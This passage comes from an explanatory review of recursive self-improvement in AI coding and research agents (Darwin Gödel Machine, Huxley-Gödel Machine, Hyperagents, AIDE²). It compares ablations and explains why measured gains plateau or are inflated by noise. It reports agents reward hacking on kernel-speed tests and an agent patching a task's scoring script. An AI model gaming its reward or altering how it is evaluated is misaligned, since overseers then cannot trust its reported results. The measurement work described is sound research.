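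Robeyns and colleagues hoped that better coding would help the agent in later rounds. Their results can't show whether it did, because they include no run in which the original agent made every change. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, published a month later, includes that comparison.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine with one agent, which could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then had five steps:

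1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted repair and the benchmark's hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
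5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could propose changes that contain the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the modified code and found no sign of this.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1, or 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. In this way, the formula directs some of the search to agents that nobody has yet tried to build on.

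After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Most of what the agent built was ordinary engineering. It built ways to view selected lines of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also made several attempts at a task and asked another model to choose the best. One version checked whether its repair was empty or changed only the test files, and if so tried again, for up to three attempts in total. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

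Zhang and colleagues then gave the evolved agents different models and different tests:

| Where the agent evolved | New test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
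| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gains of the agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. The one that evolved on Polyglot gained little more than a point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, so its advantage was probably in large part specific to o3-mini. These tests measure how well an evolved agent writes code for other people's projects, not how well it improves an agent.

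### What happened when the improver could not change

Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system with one part removed. In the most important version, the original agent wrote every change, even to much later agents. In another, the system always built on the latest working agent instead of choosing from an archive. A third kept the archive but always built on the highest-scoring agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could edit code (SWE-bench) |
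|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The fixed improver still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain. Letting the improver change added another 11 points. The last column more directly indicates that the improver itself got better. Of 80 new agents, 41 could still edit code in the full system, compared with 26 with the fixed improver.

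One plausible reason is that the original agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, which makes it easy to break something. Once an agent could edit part of a file, it could also change its own code more safely, as the coding argument predicts. But an agent can make that fix only once, and its editing tools may not get much better afterward. A single large improvement early in the run could produce the whole 11-point gap.

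The gap is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Ten points on Polyglot is only five of 50 tasks, and 11 points on SWE-bench is 22 of 200. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the version with the fixed improver varied as little, a ten-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the fixed-improver version. Some of the extra cost comes from testing good agents on more tasks, and some from agents that use more computing per task. The fixed improver might have come closer if both versions had been given equal budgets instead of equal numbers of rounds.

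The version without an archive could also change its improver but gained only three points, so an editable improver is not enough by itself. This version kept bad changes as long as the agent could still edit code, so every later agent inherited the damage. The comparison with the version that always chose the best agent is a fairer test of the archive, and it puts the archive's benefit at about 10 points on SWE-bench.

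With newer models, progress seems to depend less on whether the improver itself changes. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran a similar comparison in *SelfSearch*, starting with an agent adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agents saw no benchmark tasks while they evolved. Each read records of earlier self-modification attempts, looked for places where the editing had gone badly, and changed its own code to fix them. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the final agents on 120 SWE-bench tasks. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average score by 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 models and by 2.9 points with DeepSeek V4 models, a difference of two to four tasks. Chance could explain either result, because the differences are small and the researchers ran only one search per model. The agents also started at 75.0% and 81.7%, so they had less room to improve than the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

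*SelfSearch* also describes a tool that helped with improving agents but not with ordinary work. The GPT agents built a reader for the long records of earlier editing sessions, and used it to find and copy useful code from each other. When Yang and colleagues later ran the agents on 269 benchmark tasks, the agents never used the reader, but on 8.6% of the tasks they used a text-search tool they had built for the same purpose. A benchmark score would therefore not reflect any help the reader gave in the next round of improvement.

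### Judging an agent by its descendants

If benchmark scores miss tools like that, a system that chooses parents by score may pass over its best improvers. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by tracking each agent's descendants. They use "clade", the biologist Julian Huxley's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score, at the end of the search, of the best agent in its clade.

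Nobody knows that score while the search is still running, so the system estimates it by pooling the tests that the whole clade has taken so far:

estimate = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

For example, suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests, and each of its two children passes 3 of 10. Pooling these results gives A an estimate of 12/30, or 40%. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 7, so its estimate is 17/30, or about 57%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as the next parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B.

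The choice is partly random, but less so as the budget runs out. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so a weak agent doesn't use up a full set of tests. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof covers a restricted setting in which only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and each modification uses one unit of it. The practical system has only an estimate of clade metaproductivity, so the proof supports using the measure as a target but doesn't guarantee good choices.

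To find out how well each method picks parents, Wang and colleagues compared its measure for each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. For their own measure, they left out the branch that contained the best descendant, since otherwise the answer would have been part of the prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction:

| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
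| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage shrinks on SWE-bench (0.51, against 0.44 and 0.41) but grows on Polyglot.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's own score is a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. That is reasonable advice for choosing parents, but it doesn't show that good coders are poor improvers. The first agent in a search is the ancestor of all the others, so it gets credit for the best descendant, even though its own score is usually among the lowest. Agents that appear late tend to score higher but have little time to produce descendants. Both effects would weaken the correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' scores even if better coders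 were always better improvers. An agent may also have good descendants because its design leaves room for useful changes, rather than because it is skilled at making them.

The benefit for the final agents was modest. Wang and colleagues ran all three methods from the same starting agent, which solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and allowed each method 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Self-Improving Coding Agent's 30, though the Self-Improving Coding Agent repeatedly crashed after 360 tests. The methods differed more in computing time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it creates and tests agents in parallel.

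A later comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) supports this. On 60 harder tasks, the two methods started at 60.0% and reached 88.3% and 86.7%, a difference between them of about one task. A third method, ELITE, reached 85.6% without testing any candidate agent on benchmark tasks. It inspected the agent's source code for limitations, combined several changes, and required only that the new version pass basic checks of its structure and operation.

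In a longer run with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On related tasks that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about level with SWE-agent, a human-designed agent that scored 39.6% with the same model.

None of this shows an improver getting better during a run. People wrote the rule for choosing parents, and it stayed the same throughout. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that better search results do not establish that the search mechanism itself has evolved. Zhang's group measured the improver separately in its next project.

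### An improver that rewrites itself

*Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026 and revised in November, reports experiments in which the improver could edit its own code along with the rest of the agent. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), which also lets an agent change how it makes revisions, hypothesizes that systems with fixed improvers stall when they keep encountering failures that their way of diagnosing problems can't explain.

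Zhang and colleagues began with a very simple program that solved a task by calling the model once and returning the reply. For self-improvement, they gave the program the location of its code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and told it to modify any part of the code. They ran each method five times and reported the median.

In one experiment, each run combined two kinds of task. In the first, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing as it learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

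| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original improver writes every change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The hyperagents did much better than the versions with a fixed improver or no archive. Many of their robot rewards led the robot to jump, whereas those from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often led it only to stand tall. But the overall results of the hyperagents and the adapted machine were not significantly different. The editable improver may therefore have replaced the people who adapted the older system, without clearly outperforming them.

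The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were not in the required format, not because the model had no ability to judge papers. Results in one agent's notes imply that about half of its practice papers had been accepted. If the test papers were similar, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so fixing the format could account for much of the rise to 0.71.

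The hyperagents had no visible advantage on Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine already worked well. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 0.142 to 0.307. This fits the coding argument, which implies that an editable improver matters less when the task is itself coding.

### The memory and the performance tracker

Two of the things the improver wrote for itself have nothing to do with papers or robots. One is a performance tracker, which stores each version's score and calculates a trend by subtracting the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five. This helps the improver tell a real decline from one bad result, which several models in Evo-Bench failed to do.

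The other is a memory of what earlier changes had done. In one run, the improver recorded that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only 25% of them. Version 64 was slightly less accurate, at 61%, but more balanced. The improver planned to combine their strengths. It then noted that version 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of the papers with an accuracy of 52%, and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

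From reading the code and notes, Zhang and colleagues think features like these explain why the improvers got better. They could test this by deleting the memory or the tracker from a late improver and seeing how much worse it became.

### Moving the improver to a new task

To measure an improver's ability, Zhang and colleagues define improvement within k rounds, or imp@k. An improver starts from a given agent and has k rounds to produce better ones. A separate set of tasks then decides which of the new agents is best, and

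imp@k = the best new agent's test score − the starting agent's test score.

The improver can't change during these rounds. If it starts with an agent that scores 0.20 and its best new agent scores 0.45, its imp@k is 0.25.

They applied this measure, with k = 50, to grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, a task new to all the improvers. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing ones whose descendants had improved a great deal. They also separated each hyperagent's two parts to check whether the benefit came from a better improver or from a task-solving agent that was easier to adapt.

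| Parts taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Improver and task-solving agent | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Task-solving agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |

The late improver gained 0.62 when it started from the same agent as the original improver, which usually gained nothing. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an improver got better at improving agents. Improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing, so experience with papers and robots was not enough by itself.

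It is less clear how general the new ability is. The starting agent scored zero on both mathematics and paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and the late improvers came from runs that had already dealt with that problem once. Grading a proof is also fairly similar to reviewing a paper, since both require a model to read a technical document and choose one of a few verdicts. A harder test would start with an agent that already works properly and require improvements to something quite different, such as a program that schedules deliveries.

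One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments partly meets that description. They combined a late improver with ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader, and let the system evolve for 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This four-point gain over a good human design is useful, but far smaller than the gain when the starting agent couldn't format its answers.

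*Improve How You Improve* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tests changes to how it improves itself. The robot searches a building for several objects, and between searches it can revise both its navigation program and the rules it uses to diagnose and repair that program. It accepts new repair rules only after they have produced a navigation change that works in a short trial. On one benchmark, the robot's success rate was 63.1%, against 54.2% for the system it was built on. That gain combines better navigation with better repair rules, and the programs start afresh with each new set of objects, so improvements have little time to build on one another.

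### Whether the rate of improvement grows

Recursive self-improvement requires a better improver, but a better improver doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. The comparison on mathematics grading used improvers from two stages, the start of a run and a later point. Researchers would need improvers from at least three stages to show that the rate of improvement was growing. Suppose an improver from the start of a run gains 2 points in 50 rounds, one from round 50 gains 10, and one from round 100 gains 11. The improver got better both times, but by 8 points the first time and only 1 the second. Gains of 2, 10 and 30 points would be much stronger evidence that improvement was self-reinforcing.

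Zhang and colleagues tested whether gains accumulate by letting the transferred hyperagents keep editing themselves while they worked on mathematics grading. After 200 rounds, their median score was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for hyperagents that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a faster start but had little effect on their final scores.

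The same hyperagents had already reached 0.63 after 50 rounds with their improvers held fixed, so another 150 rounds and the freedom to keep changing the improver barely raised the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that progress gets harder at higher scores. The grading benchmark may also have left little room to improve, since ProofAutoGrader scored only 0.67 on the same test. The experiment found no sign of acceleration, but if the benchmark did leave little room, the result is weak evidence about whether the improvers were still getting better.

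Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They report early results from letting the system also revise how it chooses parents, and take these as a sign that more of the process could become editable.

So better agents can be better at improving agents. The effect was fairly large when the original improver had an obvious handicap, such as having to overwrite whole files or keeping no record of what it had tried. It was much smaller in *SelfSearch*, where newer models began with higher scores. An improver may have only a few such handicaps, and once it has removed them, it must find something else about itself to improve to make further gains.

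## How gains change over many rounds

An improver would make progress for as long as it kept finding such handicaps, and then level off. Several researchers have run loops for dozens or hundreds of attempts, and in most of them progress is fast at first and then slows. This pattern comes partly from the agents and partly from how people score versions, pick the best ones and plot the results.

### How to read a progress curve

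Gains in a percentage score shrink as the score approaches 100%, even if an agent removes the same share of its errors each round. Suppose an agent's score rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%. The gain falls from ten points to five, but the error rate halves both times, from 20% to 10% to 5%. The second step saves less work for someone who corrects the errors by hand, but the share of errors removed may matter more to someone judging the improver, especially if the remaining errors are the hard ones.

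Many charts show only the best score so far. That line cannot fall, even if later versions are worse, and a lucky score can raise it. Suppose 80 identical agents each pass 40% of tasks in the long run, and each is tested on its own 50 independently drawn tasks. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The best of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring agent would look about 17 points better than it is.

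Experimenters usually give every agent the same tasks, which reduces the effect. No agent then gets an easier test than another, and luck matters little on tasks that agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail. If agents had an 85% chance of success on 20 of the 50 tasks and a 10% chance on the other 30, the average would still be 40%, but the winner's advantage from luck would shrink to about 11 points.

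Luck can even produce a series of apparent improvements. If researchers test 100 equally good agents one after another, and the scores differ only by chance, the second agent has a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the third has a one-in-three chance, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. These chances add up to about 4.2, so a chart of the best score would show about four improvements even though no agent was better than the first. Most would come early, with only about 1.5 expected after the 21st agent.

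A lucky score can also hold back later progress if the system compares every new version with it. Suppose a version that would average 60 over many runs happens to score 65. Later versions that would average 63 will probably lose to it, so progress appears to plateau although the improver is still finding better versions. Rerunning the current best version from time to time would expose the problem.

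Whether progress seems to accelerate also depends on the horizontal axis. An agent whose score after t hours is t/(t + 10) reaches 9% after one hour, 50% after ten and 91% after a hundred. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in time takes up the same width, these scores form an S-shaped curve that seems to accelerate in its first half. But the agent gains nine points in the first hour and fewer than three in the tenth, so on an ordinary axis the curve flattens from the start. The average curve across 134 tasks in EdgeBench, a benchmark from July 2026, has this log-sigmoid shape, but EdgeBench measures how agents learn within an environment, not how they modify themselves.

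### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, kept a detailed record of a long run on an agent's own harness. The company's system, AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), works on a research agent that tries to improve a piece of code through repeated experiments. The agent starts with existing code and a way to score it, then builds a tree of versions by drafting new approaches, fixing broken ones and refining promising ones.

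A second agent, the improver, rewrites the research agent. At each step it reads the earlier versions and their grades, then edits the code of the best one. The new version has to work through a fixed set of tasks. In some it trains machine-learning models, in others it finds good solutions to the sort of problems set in programming contests, and in the rest it improves the harnesses of other agents. Its grade is

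g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ),

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and rₜ is the solution's score on private data. While it works, the agent sees only a public score. Every version has the same budget in dollars for a given task, so a version cannot raise its grade just by spending more.

The improver was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted version becomes the code that the improver edits next. But the improver (I in Liu and colleagues' formula) stayed the same throughout the main run while X improved, so the run is closer to the fixed-improver searches that the sceptics have in mind.

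The improver proposed 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, beat the best grade so far. Together they raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the production agent's 0.749.

One run produced seven successive improvements, but two further runs of the same procedure produced only two and four. The average of 4.3 is very close to the 4.2 that luck alone would be expected to produce among 100 equally good agents, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that the agent got better. The timing of the seven improvements is stronger evidence, because five came after step 20, where luck alone would be expected to produce about 1.5. New best scores due to luck should also be rarer in practice than in that calculation, since many rewrites make an agent clearly worse. For instance, one rewrite that let another model choose between solutions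 in knockout comparisons scored 0.090 below the best version at the time.

Individual decisions to accept or reject a rewrite are still uncertain. Accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. Several rejected ideas fell short by 0.007 or less, so some of them may have been as good as the version they would have replaced. The private scores did help weed out weak changes, since about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public score.

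### Most of the gain came in the first half

The grades helped to select the versions, so tests that played no part in the selection give a better picture of how the agent progressed. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting agent and the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four such tests. ALE-Bench contains long optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research codebases for the agent to improve. In the fourth, a task based on WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model.

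| Test | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

On three of the four tests, all or nearly all of the improvement came by step 47, and later changes were smaller than their statistical uncertainty. Only ALE-Bench had a clear later gain, of 77 points after an earlier gain of 177. The grade used for selection kept rising in the second half, but little of that rise carried over to most of the other tests, which a chart of the best grade would not show.

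This is partly because the starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each new prompt, so its prompts grew throughout a job. On FML-Bench, five of its runs ended early because the prompt no longer fitted into the model's context window. The two later versions avoided this problem by keeping only a short summary. By the end of a job, the final version's prompts were typically about 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts let an agent make more attempts for the same money. The output trimmer made the same kind of saving on a smaller scale, and an agent can make each of these repairs only once.

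The final version also searched differently. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from a single early draft. The final version sorted its solutions into five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and usually favoured strategies that had scored well or that it had tried less often. Every five steps, it took its best solution and continued it with a different strategy, so it could change approach when one stopped working. AIDE² thus found a remedy for plateaus in the research agent's work, but its own improver still always edited the best version of the agent so far.

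Some of what it built had no effect. One rule marked down solutions far from the median of the best candidates, to stop the agent from choosing one with a lucky high score. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the test runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. They acknowledge that the final code is complex and that they do not know which parts drive its performance and which are leftovers.

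The final version also includes a patch for one task's scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But a solution that failed one case could now get credit for the others, so the repair may explain part of the rise in the grade. The patch also means that an agent's code could alter how people measured the agent, which Weng advises against.

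### The comparison with two years of human work

The production agent is easier to beat than "two years of human development" suggests. On ALE-Bench it scored slightly below the starting agent, a pared-down version of an older Weco design. On WeatherBench 2 its lead over the starting agent was well within the uncertainty. On FML-Bench it did much better than the starting agent and also beat six other research agents, including Weco's original AIDE. The final version led the production agent by only 0.3 points on that benchmark.

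The production agent's developers may also have had other aims. A commercial agent has to stay compatible with existing features and be simple enough for engineers to maintain, while AIDE² only had to raise a grade. Still, the comparison shows that an automated search can match human engineers on these tests in about a week, once people have supplied the tasks, the private scores and the improver.

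Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to game their scores. They had each agent write faster kernels for graphics chips and told it how fast each kernel ran in isolation. They then inserted the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it looked more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that gain in training.

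By this measure, the starting agent hacked its reward in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 and the production agent both in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The final version and the production agent differ by only three cases, but the fall from the starting agent to the final version is nine cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. The selection rule is a plausible reason for the fall, because an agent that exploited the public score would tend to do badly on the private one, and AIDE² would then discard it. The final version also includes a reminder in every code-writing prompt that private data will decide the score. The experiment does not identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

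### Putting the improved agent in charge

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the ignition test to check whether an improved agent was also a better improver. They had two improvers work on the version from step 47, each in three runs of 50 steps. One was the production agent, as before, and the other was the step-47 version itself.

The average final grade was 0.782 with the production agent as the improver and 0.780 with the step-47 version. Runs with the step-47 version got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, so the step-47 version would be about twice as fast if the difference is real. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because they did only three runs with each agent, and say that a firmer answer would be too expensive.

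In the main run, the production agent also continued from the step-47 version and finished at 0.778, so changing the improver made almost no difference to the final score. Gemini 3 Flash may not be able to do much better on these tasks with this budget, whatever harness it runs in. Or real improvements near this level may be too small to distinguish from noise in the grade. Either would produce a plateau that a better improver could not easily get past.

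The test is also demanding, because the production agent was already a strong improver before the run began. Matching it could represent progress. To find out whether the agent became a better improver during the run, Weco would have to test the starting agent as the improver too. That would be closer to the comparison in *Hyperagents*, where late improvers did much better than the original one.

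### Why small gains fail to add up

Noise was also the main obstacle in Henry Pan's *Self-Improving Harness Is an Experiment Design Problem* (2026), in which one model repeatedly edited the harness that another model used to attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pan concludes that a model can propose a meaningful one-time change, but that making such changes compound without human supervision is hard. Pan attributes this difficulty mostly to the design of the experiments. The early ones used only four or five tasks each, and later ones used 12 to 14 with repeated runs.

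With five tasks, a single lucky success changes the score by 20 points. Even 14 tasks are few for detecting small improvements. Suppose a harness passes half of its attempts and an edit raises this to 55%. If attempts are independent, each version needs about 800 attempts before the expected difference is twice its standard error. With 14 tasks, that means running every task about 57 times for each version.

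A loop that tests each edit with too few runs can make the harness worse, even though every edit it accepts appears to improve it. Suppose one proposed edit in ten adds 5 points and the other nine each subtract 5. If the system runs the old and new versions 70 times each and keeps any edit that scores higher, it will keep about 72% of the good edits and 28% of the bad ones. Because bad edits are nine times as common, the harness loses about 0.9 points per proposed edit on average. With 800 runs per version, the system would keep 98% of the good edits and only 2% of the bad ones, and the harness would gain about 0.4 points per proposed edit.

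The model proposing the edits is equally good in both cases, so better testing alone turns a decline into steady progress, which supports Pan's explanation. Early gains are also easier to keep because even a crude test can detect them. Adding a missing search tool might raise the score by 30 points, while the fifth refinement of that tool might raise it by one. If the number of attempts stays fixed as gains shrink, chance will determine a growing share of the decisions about which edits to keep. This could also explain some of the early peaks in Evo-Bench.

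More testing costs money, however, so an agent has to balance trying more ideas against testing each one properly. AIDE² spent far more on evaluating its versions than on proposing them. An agent could therefore speed up its later progress more by building a cheaper or more reliable test than by building a better tool for the tasks themselves.

### What hundreds of experiments leave over

Karpathy's autoresearch avoided some of this noise by measuring training results directly, but it still kept only about 20 of its roughly 700 changes, or 3%. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the agent took about two days to find the 20 or so changes it kept, working on a 12-layer model, and that their gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model.

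A shorter run had a much higher success rate, with 15 improvements in 83 experiments (18%), according to a chart from Karpathy's repository reproduced by Garry's List. At that rate, 700 experiments would have produced about 126 improvements instead of 20. The comparison fits a search in which the useful changes come early and later experiments fail, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

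Most of the changes in the shorter run adjusted numbers already in the training program. For example, the agent halved the amount of text the model processed before each update and raised some of the learning rates. It also reduced how far back certain layers could access the text, first to a quarter of its length and later to an eighth. Gains from adjustments like these tend to run out as each setting nears its best value. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on an internal model after 37 experiments overnight, according to Fortune (2026). A gain that large from so few experiments may be due more to how much room for improvement the starting point left than to the agent's ability.

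Karpathy later ran a second round, which cut the time by about 8%, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, after an 11% cut in the first. This time he told the agent to look for ideas in another project that speeds up the training of similar models. It came back with more adjustments and new pieces of architecture, some of which helped. The second round's gain therefore depended partly on Karpathy knowing where to look.

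### When people widen the search

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records the same pattern in much more detail. Over ten weeks, a single agent designed an unusual type of image-recognition model. It proposed one change at a time, wrote the code, trained the model and logged the result, and it kept the change only if accuracy rose. It tried about 100 changes, using some 2,400 hours of GPU time. The agent was improving an image model, not its own harness, so the experiment shows how a search develops when the agent can improve itself only by taking notes.

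On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose by 26.9 points in total, and the first change accounted for 21.4 of them, or 79.5%. That change added a feedforward layer, which is standard in this family of models but was missing from the starting design. The size of the first gain depended heavily on what people had left out, as it did with the missing search tool in Evo-Bench.

The table gives the rest of the work on CIFAR-10, with the share of the remaining errors that each stage removed.

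| Stage | Changes tried | Changes kept | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic architecture | 6 | 4 | 69.67% to 92.52% | 75% |
| Training settings and layout | 7 | 5 | 92.52% to 94.11% | 21% |
| Further adjustments | 29 | 6 | 94.11% to 95.10% | 17% |
| After people widened the search | 21 | 8 | 95.10% to 96.59% | 30% |

The slowdown also appears when gains are measured as a share of the remaining errors. In the third stage, each attempt removed on average only about 0.6% of them, far less than before. One change, turning off a technique that blends training images together, brought 0.68 of the 0.99 points, and the other five accepted changes brought between 0.01 and 0.13 points each. A gain of 0.01 points is one more correct image in 10,000, and training the same model again could easily reverse it.

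Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers and other people's code, encouraged it to change the model's code as well as its settings, and required it to base each idea on a published result or state that it was speculating. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Each attempt now removed about 1.7% of the remaining errors, nearly three times as much as in the long slow stage. The language model was the same, so the earlier plateau was not the limit of what the agent could achieve. Safdar and Saadeldin caution that because they made the changes all at once, nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the papers or from the new instructions.

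This supports the reply that new tools can reopen a search more than the idea that agents will reopen it themselves. People decided that the agent was stuck and chose the remedy. They also noticed that the research log had become too long for the agent to use well, and had the agent write a short summary to read alongside it. A self-building agent would have needed to recognise both problems itself.

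The agent did sometimes recognise that it was stuck. In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, it kept only two of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. After the more successful of the two, it tried five small variations on the same idea, and all of them failed. It wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. When it then tried something different, that failed too, and the researchers ended the experiment.

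Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this on the rule that a change is kept only if it beats the current best design. Under that rule, an agent has little reason to try a bold idea that might need several adjustments before it improves the design. It also cannot return to an older design or combine two changes that failed separately. But the rule does not explain everything, because after a bold idea failed, the agent stuck to cautious ones for several rounds even when the rules allowed another bold attempt.

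They suggest, but have not tested, requiring the agent to try a new type of idea at regular intervals and letting it develop several designs side by side. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive works on a similar principle, and in its ablations the archive contributed about as much as having an improver that could change. AIDE² did something similar when it changed its research agent to continue the best solution under a new strategy. Good ideas may therefore remain when a search slows down under a simple keep-or-discard rule, but the agents in these long runs mostly needed a person or a better search rule to find them.

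## Do the gains hold beyond the tests that selected them?

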